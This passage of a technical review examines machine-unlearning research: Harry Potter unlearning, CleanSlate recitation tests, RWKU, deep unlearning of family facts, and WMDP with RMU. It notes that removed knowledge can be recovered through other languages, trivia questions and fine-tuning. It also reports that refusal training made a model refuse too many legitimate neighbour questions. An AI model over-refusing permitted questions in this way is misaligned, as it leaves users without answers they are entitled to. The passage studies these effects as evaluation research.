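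Some of the correct answers are weak evidence, since a model that had never read the books could guess that a dragon guards the treasure, but it couldn't guess the name Aragog. The invented titles, which replace the name of the series but keep the fact, are about what one would expect from training that rewarded a substitute for each distinctive name. The screen and the repeated attempts made leaks easier to find, so the search shows that leaks exist but not how common they are. *The Boy Who Survived* (Shostack, 2024) used no screen and got explicit mentions of *Harry Potter* from two of ten informal prompts. One of them credited the series to Terry Pratchett.

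Lynch, Guo and colleagues (2024) tested the model more systematically in *Eight Methods to Evaluate Robust Unlearning in LLMs*. They remeasured familiarity and found it 77 percent lower than the original model's, whereas Eldan and Russinovich's figures give a fall of 98 percent. Different grading methods may explain part of the gap. Eldan and Russinovich had found GPT-4 inaccurate as a grader and inspected the final completions by hand, while Lynch and colleagues relied on GPT-4.

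Much of the forgetting persisted on this measure. The unlearned model stayed less familiar with *Harry Potter* than the original when the prompts were in Spanish or Russian, although the original did poorly in those languages too. *Rethinking LLM Memorization through the Lens of Adversarial Compression* (2024) reports that questions in Russian easily bring out facts about Harry, but the example it prints is only the basic fact that he is a character by J.K. Rowling. A few such facts could survive even when average familiarity is low. Familiarity recovered more when the prompt included a summary of the series or the first lines of the first book, and fine-tuning on 8,000 sentences from the novels brought it close to the original model's level.

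The result changed most when Lynch and colleagues replaced completion prompts with 1,239 trivia questions. The unlearned model did nearly as well as the original when choosing between two answers, and better than the original when writing short answers. *Erasing Conceptual Knowledge from Language Models* (2024) likewise found that the model could still answer multiple-choice questions about the books.

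Lynch and colleagues suspect that the familiarity measure favors the method, because a model can do well on it by avoiding *Harry Potter* vocabulary, which is what the training taught. This explains the two-choice result, since a model can choose the letter A without using that vocabulary, but not the short answers, which often require a name. A better explanation for both may be that the training text was mostly running prose, so the model learned to continue stories differently but changed much less in how it answers questions. The knowledge also remained in the model's activations. Simple classifiers trained on them answered easy questions as accurately for the unlearned model as for the original.

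Meanwhile, the model had lost some knowledge it should have kept. Its familiarity fell in four of the five related subjects that Lynch and colleagues tested, including English mythology and the production of the *Harry Potter* films.

Whether the correct trivia answers count as failures depends on what unlearning is meant to achieve. Eldan and Russinovich aimed to imitate a model retrained without the forget set, which could still have learned about Aragog from film reviews or fan sites. But a correct answer about him contradicts the claim that the method erased the model's ability to recall *Harry Potter* content. *Harry Potter is Still Here!* (2025) compares unlearned models with one that never saw the novels, though that model isn't a retrained version of any of them.

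Eldan and Russinovich expected their method to work less well on non-fiction, which has fewer invented names and more abstract ideas. *Revisiting Who's Harry Potter* (2024) later extended the method to people, whose names are also easy to replace.

### Where the words of a song turn up

In *What to Forget in Unlearning?*, Jha, Allouah and colleagues (2026) chose a narrower target. They want a model to stop reciting a work but keep its knowledge of the contents. A model that has unlearned the first *Harry Potter* novel should still be able to answer that the Dursleys make Harry sleep in the cupboard under the stairs. This definition specifies what counts as a trace of the target, which the earlier experiments left open. But the developer still has to decide which text to use for the unlearning, which they call forget set curation. Their benchmark, CleanSlate, tests this choice on 4,616 songs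 from the Billboard charts of 1970 to 2025 and on 50 books, most of them from the free online library Project Gutenberg.

To measure reciting, they cut each work into overlapping passages of 200 characters. The model reads the first 100 characters, x, and its score is the probability that it continues with exactly the next 100, z:

$$p_z = \prod_{t=1}^{|z|} p_\theta(z_t \mid x, z_{<t})$$

The formula multiplies the probabilities of the tokens z₁, z₂ and so on, each given everything before it. A passage is extractable if the product is at least 0.001, so a user could expect to see it about once in a thousand tries. This threshold is more demanding than it sounds. If the 100 characters make up 25 tokens, the model has to give each correct token a probability of about 76 percent on average, because 0.76²⁵ ≈ 0.001.

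Jha and colleagues count a work as extractable if at least 5 percent of its passages are, so a model may still be unable to recite most of it. In the 50 works they chose for Llama-3.1-8B, only 599 of the 8,513 passages, or 7 percent, were extractable before any unlearning. In songs, the extractable passages are mostly in the chorus.

The chorus is also the part of a song most likely to appear outside lyrics pages. Jha and colleagues searched a corpus used to train the Olmo 3 language models for exact matches with "Never Gonna Give You Up". Matches of at least five words covered 94.2 percent of the song's words, and matches of at least 25 words covered 56.4 percent. The matches came from at least 147 documents. The sources include a Python file that stores the lyrics, a Stack Overflow answer that uses them as filler text, a newspaper report about a flash mob and a food review that works the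 chorus into a passage about a sandwich.

"Red Terror" by The Weeknd came out after the corpus was complete, but about a fifth of its text appears there in matches of at least seven words, because the song quotes a poem from 1910. A model may also be able to recite lyrics without having been trained on a copy. Two models that are older than "Drive", another of his songs, give high probabilities to parts of its chorus, probably because the lines repeat and the first 100 characters contain most of what comes next. A search for the training documents behind such a passage would find nothing to delete.

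Exact matches are also limited evidence because they miss translations and paraphrases, and because any large corpus contains short matches with almost any English text. Jha and colleagues found that extractable passages tend to be where matches are densest, but they don't claim that the matching documents caused the model to learn those passages.

### Searching for the forget set

Jha and colleagues then compared ways of choosing the forget set. They searched two corpora with BM25, a standard method that ranks pieces of text by the words they share with the requested work, giving rare words more weight. On one corpus they also used Infini-gram, which looks for the longest exact matches. They made training examples from the retrieved text in the same format as the test passages, with at most 128 per requested work.

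For comparison, they built a forget set from the requested works, cut into exactly the passages used in the test. They present it as a check on the evaluation, not as a practical method. Because the model is tested on the same passages it was trained to forget, its score can show that unlearning is able to suppress them, but not that the suppression would hold if a user started the quotation somewhere else.

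They first unlearned with SimNPO, a simplified form of NPO. Where NPO compares the forget text's probability with its probability under the original model, SimNPO uses only the current model's average loss per token, written ℓ̄:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SimNPO}} = -\frac{2}{\beta}\log\sigma\big(\beta(\bar\ell-\delta)\big), \qquad \sigma(u)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-u}}$$

Training reduces this quantity by raising ℓ̄, which makes the forget text less likely. Jha and colleagues set β to 2 and δ to 0, and with these values the updates weaken quickly as the text becomes improbable. The slope of the loss is about −0.73 for a passage whose tokens each have a probability of 76 percent, but only −0.02 at 10 percent per token.

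Averaged over six models, the search-built sets cut the number of extractable passages by about 21 percent in the works requested for removal and by slightly more, 23 to 26 percent, in all the other works. The set made from the test passages cut the number by 99.4 percent in the requested works and 86.3 percent in the others. The models also lost an average of 5.5 percentage points on six tests of general ability and 6.5 points on factual questions about the works. Qwen3-8B's accuracy on the factual questions fell from about 35 to 13 percent, although the aim was to preserve this knowledge.

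The averages for the search-built sets hide large differences between models. Two of the smaller ones, Olmo-3-7B and Qwen3-8B, hardly changed, losing 1 to 3 percent of their extractable passages in the requested works. The largest, Olmo-3-32B, lost 43 to 45 percent in the requested works and 31 to 36 percent in the others. Llama-3.1-8B did the opposite of what the developer would want, losing more in the other works (51 to 56 percent) than in the requested ones (17 to 29 percent).

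Jha and colleagues next reused the same forget sets with two other unlearning methods, UNDIAL and RMU, on three of the models. UNDIAL trains the model to match an edited version of its original predictions. For each token of the forget text, it subtracts 10 from the original model's logit for the correct token and uses the resulting probabilities as the target. A correct token that had a probability of 90 percent gets a target of about 0.04 percent, while the alternatives keep their relative proportions. RMU disturbs the model's activations on forget text. The table shows the average reduction in extractable passages, first for the requested works and then for all others.

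| Forget set | SimNPO | UNDIAL | RMU |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25, pretraining corpus | 10.5% / 18.7% | 98.2% / 83.5% | 32.8% / 35.5% |
| BM25, mid-training corpus | 6.8% / 20.1% | 92.9% / 86.5% | 37.4% / 48.2% |
| Infini-gram, mid-training corpus | 7.9% / 20.6% | 84.5% / 79.0% | 34.8% / 44.3% |
| Test passages | 100.0% / 84.9% | 100.0% / 84.1% | 67.5% / 66.1% |

The same set of text, built by search, led to 10.5, 98.2 or 32.8 percent forgetting, depending on the unlearning method. If Jha and colleagues had tried only SimNPO, they might have concluded that search doesn't find the right text. But with UNDIAL, that text was enough to suppress nearly every extractable passage in the requested works.

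SimNPO's fading updates may explain part of this. A food review that quotes one line of a song is mostly text the model can't predict, so SimNPO has little effect on it. Jha and colleagues also ran SimNPO over the forget set only once, with the forget loss weighted at an eighth of the retain loss, but ran UNDIAL twice with equal weights. These weights don't translate directly into strength because the losses aren't on a common scale, but the table still compares three particular set-ups as much as three formulas. A fairer comparison would vary the strength of each method and plot its trade-off frontier.

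RMU's average cut of 32.8 percent combines a 97.0 percent cut in Llama with almost no change in the other two models, so it describes none of the three. Llama's score also fell from about 51 percent to 2 percent on a test of school mathematics and from about 65 percent to zero on a set of reasoning problems, and a model in that state can't recite much of any text.

The forget sets also differed in size: for Olmo-3-32B, the BM25 set from the pretraining corpus had 2,737 examples and the set of test passages had 67,323. Because the number of passes was fixed, the larger set produced about 25 times as many updates, so differences between the two sets under SimNPO could come from the choice of text or the amount of training, or both. UNDIAL's results show that a small set can be enough, at least for the three models in the table.

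Some of the figures are probably noisy too. When Jha and colleagues used the test passages to remove 50 works from Llama with SimNPO, general ability fell by an average of 10.4 points, but it fell by only 1.5 when they removed 100 works in the same way. Removing more works is unlikely to do less harm, so small differences between single results are weak evidence. The loss of the ability to recite other works was much more consistent, and occurred alongside strong suppression in every combination they tried.

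### Shared text or a general stop to reciting

Jha and colleagues suggest that unlearning the requested works makes the model perform worse on other works because their texts overlap. Songs share idioms, stock phrases and rhymes, and one web page may quote several of them. Training a model not to continue a line from one song could then make the same line less likely in another.

Another possible cause is that the model learned to stop reciting in general. Training on each forget example penalized the model for continuing a familiar opening with the familiar text. Every run used the same retain set of 1,646 examples from WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles. This set contained no song or novel that the model could go on quoting. The model could therefore meet both training objectives by writing encyclopedia prose as before and no longer completing any well-known text.

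The size of the damage suggests that unlearning made Llama stop reciting in general. Before unlearning, it could recite 11,130 passages from works outside the request. After UNDIAL trained it on the 50 requested works, it could recite about 90 percent fewer. It is very unlikely that those 50 works share wording with nine-tenths of everything else the model could recite. The model had not broken down either, since its general ability fell by less than one point on average.

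Llama's results with the search-built sets and SimNPO point the same way. The other works lost two to three times as large a share of their extractable passages as the requested works did. If overlap caused the damage, the requested works should have lost the most, because the searches selected text for its overlap with them. The other works' larger loss may come from how Jha and colleagues chose the works. A work could be requested only if the model recited at least 5 percent of it, while the remaining works include many with only a few extractable passages, perhaps just above the 0.001 threshold. A slight drop in the probability of recitation would push a larger share of those passages below the threshold. Reporting the change in each passage's probability, and not only whether it crossed the threshold, would show whether this happened.

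Shared text could still be a partial cause. The extractable passages are often choruses and famous quotations, the parts of a work most likely to appear elsewhere. BM25 may also have retrieved the lyrics of other songs with similar words, in which case the model was trained directly against works outside the request. Songs may be entangled even without shared phrases, if the model uses the same internal features for verse and rhyme in all of them.

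A first check could use CleanSlate's existing results to compare other works that share different amounts of exact text with the forget set but started with similar probabilities and similar amounts of repetition. Damage caused by shared text should grow with the overlap and nearly vanish where there is none, while damage caused by a general stop should be about the same at every level of overlap. Testing scripture, software licences and poems in other languages would show whether the damage extends beyond English songs and books.

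A more decisive experiment would use invented text, as TOFU does. Researchers could fine-tune a model until it recites three groups of passages made of random words. Group A is the target, group B shares half of its wording with A, and group C shares none. Passages in all three groups should be equally long and equally probable to the model before unlearning. If unlearning A reduces recitation of B but not C, shared text is the cause. If B and C decline equally, the model has stopped reciting in general. If C declines somewhat and B declines more, both causes contribute. Using random words avoids the stock phrases, rhymes and quotations that make real songs hard to compare. But a model may store text from fine-tuning differently from text that appeared throughout its training, so the check on real works would still be worthwhile.

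A second run of the experiment would test a remedy by adding to the retain set a fourth group of passages that the model can recite. If group C then survived, much of the damage in CleanSlate would have come from using only Wikipedia text in the retain set, and developers could reduce it by adding songs and books that the model is allowed to quote. A company worried about copyright might not bother, because it could be content with a model that recites nothing, but its users would also lose Poe's poems and *The Communist Manifesto*, which are in the benchmark and long out of copyright.

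No retain set can resolve the conflict over "Red Terror", because the song quotes lines from the 1910 poem. A request to suppress the song and a request to preserve the poem both cover those lines. If a passage lies wholly within the quotation, its opening and continuation are identical in both works, so the model cannot recite one and not the other. Someone has to decide whether the quotation belongs to the target before anyone builds a forget set.

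## Real people and family relations: facts that can be inferred from other facts

A request to forget a person may not specify any text to remove, whereas a developer who has to remove a song can search for its lyrics. *RWKU* (Jin, Cao and colleagues, 2024), short for Real-World Knowledge Unlearning, is a benchmark for such requests, with 200 famous people as targets. An unlearning method is given the model, a target's name and a short description identifying the person, but no forget set or retain set to train on.

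### A name and no data

Jin and colleagues had GPT-4 write test prompts from each person's Wikipedia page and kept those that Llama-3-8B could answer. This left 13,131 prompts, of which 3,268 are sentences to complete and 2,879 are ordinary questions. The other 6,984 are adversarial prompts, such as questions in another language or descriptions from which the model must name the person.

Another 11,379 prompts test neighbours taken from the links on the target's Wikipedia page. After Stephen King is unlearned, a model should no longer be able to name the author of *The Shining*, but it should still be able to name the actor who plays Jack Torrance in the film.

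Jin and colleagues made the forget set from text that the original model wrote about each person. They removed one person at a time and averaged the scores over 100 people. Each score below is the percentage of the correct answer's words that appear in the reply in the same order, so a good method has a low first number and a high second one.

| Method | Llama-3-8B: target / neighbours | Phi-3 Mini: target / neighbours |
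|---|---|---|
| None | 79.6 / 90.7 | 51.8 / 58.3 |
| Instruction in the prompt | 12.8 / 55.7 | 36.0 / 54.0 |
| Steering activations at run time | 34.8 / 42.6 | not reported |
| Gradient ascent | 41.9 / 79.0 | 21.6 / 50.2 |
| NPO | 26.2 / 72.6 | 23.8 / 51.3 |
| Preference for invented facts | 41.9 / 55.2 | 26.6 / 40.1 |
| Training to refuse | 33.1 / 67.4 | 51.7 / 58.8 |

On Llama, NPO lowered the target score by about two-thirds and the neighbour score by about a fifth. Telling the model to act as if it had forgotten the person lowered both scores further, but had much less effect on Phi-3, which Jin and colleagues attribute to Phi-3's weaker ability to follow instructions. With LoRA, a lighter form of training that adds small matrices to the model and trains only those, NPO on Llama left the neighbour score at 86.7 but the target score at 69.7.

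The choice of text mattered here too. When gradient ascent used the person's Wikipedia page instead of the model's own writing, the target score was almost the same (41.4), but the neighbour score was 68.1 rather than 79.0. Jin and colleagues suggest this is because the page contains a lot of irrelevant knowledge. The neighbours also came from this page, so training against it probably means training against some of them directly.

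Removing several people at once was harder. Gradient ascent began to destroy the model at 30 people, and NPO couldn't remove the targets without losing performance elsewhere.

### Whether any method does well on both

Thaker and colleagues observe that neither the original methods nor a follow-up method does well on targets and neighbours together. Results from 2026 look similar. *An Empirical Study of Reward Specification and Benchmark Reliability* (2026) uses reinforcement learning to reward the model for answers that don't reveal the target. With one such reward, a 3-billion-parameter model lost a median of 32 points on the target and 7 on neighbours, across 10 people. Gradient ascent caused similar losses in Phi-3 in 2024 (30 and 8 points), although the models differ.

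In the same study, the target score indicated little about how a model behaved. All four rewards lowered it, but on other questions some of the resulting models gave broad answers that leaked little, while others refused nearly everything. *Learning What to Forget* (2026) relies on a language model as judge and keeps the benchmark's own scores mainly for comparison with older work.

*Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* (Peleg, Singh and colleagues, 2026) reports a much better result on a different benchmark, which covers four topics, including the *Challenger* disaster, with 25 facts about each. A fact counts as forgotten only if no version of any question gets the model to reveal it, including reversed questions ("Which space shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after liftoff?") and indirect ones that don't name the topic. The retain questions start with other facts about the shuttle and move outward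 through 16 levels of distance.

After unlearning with JensUn++, the paper's own method, a Llama model with 3 billion parameters revealed none of the 25 *Challenger* facts. Its accuracy on the retain questions fell from 51.1 to 50.5 percent. Training data explains much of this success. With NPO, the model still revealed 96 percent of the facts after training on an older dataset, but only 12 percent after training on the new one. The older data also severely damaged knowledge closely related to the target. The original model answered 44 percent of questions about the shuttle's other history, such as the year of its first flight, and four of the six methods reduced this to zero when trained on the older data.

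A method can therefore do well at both forgetting and retaining when it is told which facts belong in each group and given training examples of both. *RWKU* supplies neither, so we shouldn't expect the *Challenger* result to carry over to it. The indirect questions also test only one kind of indirectness. To answer how many seconds into the flight "the disaster of January 1986" occurred, a model has to recognise the disaster and recall the deleted number, but it doesn't have to work the number out from other facts.

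### How a deleted fact can follow from what is left

Family relations make this second kind of indirectness easy to study. Wu, Yadav and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models*, use an invented family in which a model knows three things:

- k: Camila is Wyatt's mother.
- a: Xavier is Wyatt's father.
- b: Camila is Xavier's wife.

Suppose an unlearning method perfectly removes the fact that Camila is Wyatt's mother, so that the model never correctly names his mother when asked. A user can still ask who Wyatt's father is and then who that man's wife is. The wife, Camila, is probably Wyatt's mother, though in a real family she could be his stepmother. Wu and colleagues treat rules such as "a father's wife is his child's mother" as exact.

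They call a fact deeply unlearned if nobody can deduce it from what the model still knows. Let K be the facts the model knew at first, U the facts that the method removed, and R a set of rules such as "a father's wife is the mother". Ω stands for everything that follows from a set of facts when one applies the rules as often as possible. The condition is

$$k \notin \Omega(K \setminus U,\ R)$$

Removing only k fails this test, because k can be deduced from a and b. Removing k along with either a or b passes. Both of these removals are minimal, meaning that restoring either removed fact would make k deducible again. The request to forget k doesn't specify whether a or b should be removed with it.

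Each additional way to infer a fact multiplies the choices of what to remove. If three separate pairs of facts each implied k, a developer would have to remove one fact from each pair, which gives 2³ = 8 minimal sets. In Wu and colleagues' dataset, their search found between 6 and 17 minimal sets for more than half of the facts, and blocking a single fact can require removing more than 10 facts.

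Whether a removal hides k also depends on what the user already knows. Someone who was at Camila and Xavier's wedding already knows b, so removing b from the model would not hide k from this person, while removing a would. The definition covers only what follows from the model's own knowledge, so the two removals are equally good under it.

### Measuring deep unlearning

Wu and colleagues didn't want to penalise a method for choosing one minimal set over another. They therefore compare its removals with whichever minimal set U* they cover best:

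$$\text{recall}=\max_{U^*}\frac{|U\cap U^*|}{|U^*|}\qquad\qquad \text{accuracy}=\frac{|(K\setminus U^*)\setminus U|}{|K\setminus U^*|}$$

Recall is the share of the minimal set that the method removed, and accuracy is the share of all other facts that it kept. In the small family, removing only k gives a recall of 1/2 and an accuracy of 1. Removing all three facts gives a recall of 1 but an accuracy of 0, because it also removes the one fact outside the minimal set.

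Even with a recall of 1/2, k still follows from the other two facts. In general, any recall below 1 means that someone can still deduce the target, apart from errors that arise because Wu and colleagues search a sample of the minimal sets. If a method's removals do block the target, one can restore the facts that didn't need to be removed until only a minimal set is left. The method has removed every fact in that set, so its recall is 1.

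Their dataset, EDU-RELAT, describes 100 invented people through 400 family relations and 300 facts about birth years, birthplaces and jobs, with 48 rules for the family relations. They fine-tuned four language models on it and tried to remove 55 family facts, one at a time. They used gradient ascent, NPO, the subtraction formula from *Who's Harry Potter?* (applied while the model runs) and task vectors. The task vector method trains a copy of the model on the target, then subtracts the resulting change in weights from the original weights.

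Gradient ascent could remove the target alone with little loss. Wu and colleagues then increased the strength of each method until recall reached at least 0.8 and measured accuracy at that point. Depending on the model, gradient ascent kept 62 to 77 percent of the other facts, NPO 41 to 74 percent and task vectors 56 to 64 percent. The subtraction formula kept 21 percent at best. Even at 77 percent, removing one fact means losing roughly 160 of about 700, and the target can still be deduced at a recall of 0.8.

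Losses were larger among facts closer to the target. After gradient ascent, the two Llama models retained more than 80 percent of the biographical facts but only about 60 percent of the family relations.

These results are weaker evidence against the methods than they seem, because each method trained the model only on the target, with no retain set and no indication of which other facts implied it. A method could reach high recall only if the damage happened to spread to the right family facts, and damage that spreads this way will also reach facts that should be kept. The experiment shows that current methods don't find the supporting facts by themselves. It doesn't test whether they could remove those facts cleanly if someone listed them.

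### Choosing which facts to cut

Answering this question for real knowledge requires a list of the facts that support a target fact, and real inferences are rarely as strict as family rules. In *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, Wei, Niu and colleagues (2025) give the example of a company's chief executive. Unlearning may remove the fact that a certain person holds the post but leave the facts that this person signs executive decisions and attends board meetings, which are evidence of the post but not proof.

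Wei and colleagues represent what a model knows as a knowledge graph, in which people and things are points and facts are the links between them. Each link has a confidence, which they estimate from the probabilities the model gives to "yes", "no" and "unknown". A stronger language model then judges how well the links around the deleted fact support it. They found that the usual tests overestimate unlearning, and that even facts the model was unsure of could do much to reveal the deleted fact.

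Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Making LLMs Truly Forget*, use such a graph to decide what to delete. Their method, DUMIC, searches the model's knowledge for paths that lead from one end of the target fact to the other and then looks for the cheapest set of facts that breaks them all:

$$C^* = \arg\min_{C}\ \sum_{t\in C} u(t) \quad\text{where } C \text{ contains at least one fact from every path}$$

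Here u(t) is the model's confidence in fact t, so the method tends to remove facts the model is less sure of. Suppose the target is that Ron and Ginny Weasley are siblings, which can be inferred through either their father Arthur or their mother Molly. As a made-up example, let the model's confidence be 0.95 that Arthur is Ron's father, 0.80 that he is Ginny's, 0.90 that Molly is Ron's mother and 0.85 that she is Ginny's. Blocking both inferences with the lowest total confidence means removing the two facts about Ginny, for a total of 0.80 + 0.85 = 1.65. The model would forget both of Ginny's parents and keep Ron's, only because it was slightly less confident about Ginny's.

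Wang and colleagues tested this on two models from 2026, with 100 facts from *Harry Potter* as targets. They compared three forget sets: the targets alone, the targets plus every supporting fact they had found, and the targets plus the minimum cut. The first number in each cell measures how far unlearning weakened the supporting paths, where 1 means every path is broken. The second is the share of nearby facts for which the model's answer stayed the same.

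| Model and method | Targets only | All supporting facts | Cheapest cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B, gradient ascent | 0.80 / 0.89 | 0.96 / 0.71 | 0.93 / 0.75 |
| Qwen3.5-27B, NPO with a retain term | 0.56 / 0.95 | 0.95 / 0.61 | 0.88 / 0.89 |
| Gemma4-31B, gradient ascent | 0.55 / 0.89 | 1.00 / 0.00 | 0.69 / 0.91 |
| Gemma4-31B, NPO with a retain term | 0.39 / 0.93 | 1.00 / 0.20 | 0.58 / 0.84 |

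On Qwen, NPO with the minimum cut weakened the paths far more than removing the targets alone, and most nearby facts survived. This is good evidence that part of the failure in the EDU-RELAT experiment came from not knowing which facts to delete. Measuring only how much the paths weaken can be misleading, as the Gemma results show. Removing all the supporting facts with gradient ascent broke every path, but it also reduced Gemma's score on a reasoning test from 0.81 to zero. The minimum cut avoided this collapse but left many paths usable.

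In one case, even removing only the targets gave a first number of 0.80, although Wang and colleagues hadn't deliberately included the supporting facts in the forget set. Some of this is probably ordinary collateral damage. But they chose the 100 facts with the most supporting paths, all from the same fictional world, so some targets may well be supporting facts for others.

The method also gets weaker as requests accumulate. On Qwen, the average over five unlearning methods was 0.99 with 50 targets, 0.92 with 100 and 0.73 with 200. Wang and colleagues suggest that their search finds fewer of the paths for the additional targets, so more of those paths are left uncut.

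### Questions with several steps

Several other benchmarks test unlearning with multi-step questions, and unlearning can fail on them in two ways. Suppose the deleted fact is who Wyatt's mother is. Some questions depend on that fact, such as "What is the job of Wyatt's mother?" Others recover it from other facts, as when a user asks for Wyatt's father and then for the father's wife.

*Breaking Chains* (2024) proposes a defence suited to the first kind. The defence splits a question into simpler ones and measures the unlearned model's uncertainty about each, assuming that high uncertainty marks a deleted fact. It should catch the question about the mother's job. It has much less to detect when the questions go through the father, because each one is about a fact that the model was supposed to keep.

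*GONE* (2026) builds its questions from two knowledge graphs. Wikidata is a public database of facts, such as which city is the capital of which country, and ConceptNet records looser associations, such as what an object is used for. The main measures of multi-step leakage use only Wikidata, because ConceptNet's associations are too ambiguous to support reliable chains or reversed questions. This choice is sensible, but it means that the most precise results are about knowledge with the clearest links. *Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (2026) adds tests of forms of reasoning other than a simple chain, and of attempts to recover the deleted knowledge.

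### When losing a related fact is correct

These tests differ in which losses they count as damage. *RWKU* counts any loss on a neighbour. Deep unlearning requires some losses, and Wang and colleagues exclude the target's supporting facts from their score for nearby facts, so forgetting Ginny's parents doesn't lower that score.

Under the retraining standard, what a model should forget depends on which documents state the fact. Suppose a request covers Wyatt's birth certificate, which names Xavier as his father. If no other document names either of Wyatt's parents, the unlearned model should no longer name Xavier, but if a newspaper article outside the request also names him as the father, the model should still do so.

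Thaker and colleagues use this reasoning to criticise *RWKU*. They argue that if the facts to be kept are correlated with the data to be removed, effective unlearning should lower accuracy on those facts. Scoring well on the benchmark requires low scores on the target and high scores on its neighbours, which presupposes that the two are separate. The benchmark doesn't specify which data the request covers, so nobody can say how much loss would be right. Thaker and colleagues claim only that developers may be aiming for something unattainable or inconsistent with unlearning, not that doing well on both is impossible.

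The criticism is sound, but how much it matters depends on the neighbour. Many documents mention King together with the things his page links to, so some loss is likely. But Jin and colleagues also selected neighbours for popularity, and plenty of film writing names the actor who played Jack Torrance without discussing King. For such facts, the correct loss is probably small.

Some of the losses in *RWKU* are clearly damage, whatever data the request covers. After Llama was trained to refuse questions about the target, its score on neighbour questions fell from 85 to 46, while its score on completing sentences about neighbours fell only from 96 to 87. Deleting documents should affect both scores similarly. The gap suggests that the model retained most of these facts and that the training had made it refuse too many questions.

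*RippleBench* (Rinberg, Shilov and colleagues, 2025) tested eight unlearning methods with 352,961 questions at increasing distances from 584 biology topics. All eight did the most harm near the target and less further away. This pattern alone doesn't prove that the methods are at fault, because nearby topics share documents and retraining might well produce the same general pattern. But the curves differed between methods, while each method's curve was nearly the same across models. If the losses reflected only what had depended on the deleted data, the methods should have produced the same curve. Because their curves differed, at most one can match the retrained model's.

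The retraining standard also conflicts with deep unlearning. If the request covers only the sentence that states k, a retrained model can still output a and b, and anyone can combine them to deduce k. This model fully meets the retraining standard but fails at deep unlearning, with a recall of 1/2 in the small family and less than 0.1 for a target that requires removing more than 10 facts. The retraining standard suits someone who withdraws a document and wants to end its influence, while someone who wants to keep a family tie secret also needs the deduction to fail, even if that removes true facts the model learned from other sources.

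Researchers could measure the correct loss directly by using invented families, much as TOFU uses invented authors to measure forgetting. They could write documents that each state several family facts, with some facts repeated across documents, and retrain without the documents that a request covers. For each neighbour, only the difference between the unlearned model's loss and the retrained model's would count as an error.

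## Hazardous biology and cybersecurity: knowledge with harmless uses

Family relations follow rules that researchers can write down, so they can at least list the facts that would reveal a deleted relation. Nobody has such a list for the knowledge that could help someone make a biological weapon or break into a computer network. Most of that knowledge also has harmless uses. Vaccine researchers need to know how viruses infect people, and network administrators need to know how attackers get in.

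*The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduced the standard test of whether hazardous knowledge has been removed, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP). It consists of 3,668 multiple-choice questions on biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemical security. A group of academics and technical consultants developed the questions and removed sensitive information before release. Li and colleagues published them because similar tests were private and covered only a few routes to misuse. Thaker and colleagues surveyed papers from 2024 and found that 31 percent used WMDP or TOFU. Some relied on WMDP alone, although Li and colleagues had warned that this could give a false sense of safety.

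### How RMU works

Li and colleagues also introduced RMU, the method that pushes a model's activations on forget texts towards a random vector. Their forget set consists of biology papers and of cybersecurity passages from the code-sharing site GitHub, and their retain set is WikiText, the same collection of Wikipedia articles that CleanSlate used. Let h(t) be the activations that the model in training produces for token t at one chosen layer, and h₀(t) the activations that the original model produces there. Li and colleagues minimise

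$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{x\in \text{forget}}\left[\frac{1}{|x|}\sum_{t\in x}\lVert h(t)-c\,u\rVert^2\right]+\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{x\in \text{retain}}\left[\frac{1}{|x|}\sum_{t\in x}\lVert h(t)-h_0(t)\rVert^2\right]$$

The vector u is a random vector of length 1, drawn once and used for every forget text, and c sets the size of the disturbance. The first term is smallest when every token of a hazardous text produces the same meaningless activations, cu. The second term penalizes changes to the activations on retain texts, and α sets its weight. Unlike gradient ascent, RMU has a natural stopping point, because its first term can't fall below zero.

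The formula has no term for facts. Its value can be low if the model learns to recognise a certain kind of text and produce cu whenever that text appears. The effect on ordinary virology then depends on whether the model can distinguish it from the forget texts and whether the retain set includes any.

Suppose the model represents a harmless passage about viruses exactly as it represents a hazardous one, so that both must end up with the same activations h. If the harmless passage is in the retain set and the two are equally common in training, the lowest loss is at

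$$h = \frac{c\,u+\alpha h_0}{1+\alpha}$$

With α at 9, for example, h would be nine parts original and one part noise, and the model would keep both the hazardous passage and the harmless one. If the harmless passage isn't in the retain set, only the first term applies, so h becomes cu and the model loses both. Real passages are never quite identical inside a model, so training can do better than this. But a retain set of general encyclopedia articles does little to teach the model the difference between hazardous and ordinary virology.

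### What the average hides

The following results are the percentages of questions that Zephyr-7B, an open chat model, answered correctly. Blind guessing would score about 25%. SSD, another unlearning method, shrinks the weights that matter most to the forget set.

| Questions | Original | SSD | RMU |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP: hazardous biology | 63.7 | 50.2 | 31.2 |
| WMDP: hazardous cybersecurity | 44.0 | 35.0 | 28.2 |
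| College biology | 68.1 | 46.5 | 63.2 |
| Virology | 52.4 | 38.0 | 25.9 |
| College computer science | 50.0 | 35.0 | 49.0 |
| Computer security | 65.0 | 52.0 | 45.0 |
| General knowledge, all subjects | 58.1 | 40.7 | 57.1 |

RMU reduced accuracy on hazardous biology questions to 31.2 percent and lowered general-knowledge accuracy by one point. SSD removed much less of the hazardous knowledge and lowered general-knowledge accuracy by 17 points, so RMU was an advance. Li and colleagues concluded that unlearning "may be a concrete path towards reducing malicious use".

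But RMU also reduced the virology score to the level of guessing and the computer security score by 20 points. The general-knowledge score barely changed because it comes from MMLU, which has about 14,000 exam questions in 57 subjects, and only 166 of them are on virology and 100 on computer security. The unlearned model answered 44 fewer virology questions and 20 fewer computer security questions correctly, which lowers the overall score by less than half a point if every question counts equally.

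The damage looks worse after accounting for guessing, which would score 25 percent on average. RMU removed about 84 percent of the original model's score above that level on hazardous biology and about 97 percent on virology. With only 166 virology questions, the difference could easily be chance, but nothing here suggests that RMU damaged virology less than hazardous biology, its target. RMU was somewhat more selective in cybersecurity, where it removed about 83 percent of the score above guessing on hazardous questions and half of it on ordinary computer security questions.

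Li and colleagues reported these losses themselves. In their summary, they claim that RMU maintains abilities "in areas such as biology and computer science". This is fair for the two college subjects, where the model answered seven fewer of 144 questions correctly and one fewer of 100. Someone who reads only the summary and the overall average would still be misled about virology.

Some loss of virology knowledge could be correct, because a model that had never seen the biology papers in the forget set would probably know a little less about viruses in general. But it would hardly be reduced to guessing on college virology, which textbooks, lecture notes and encyclopedias all cover. As on *RippleBench*, the damage was greatest in topics close to the target.

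### Where hazardous biology ends and virology begins

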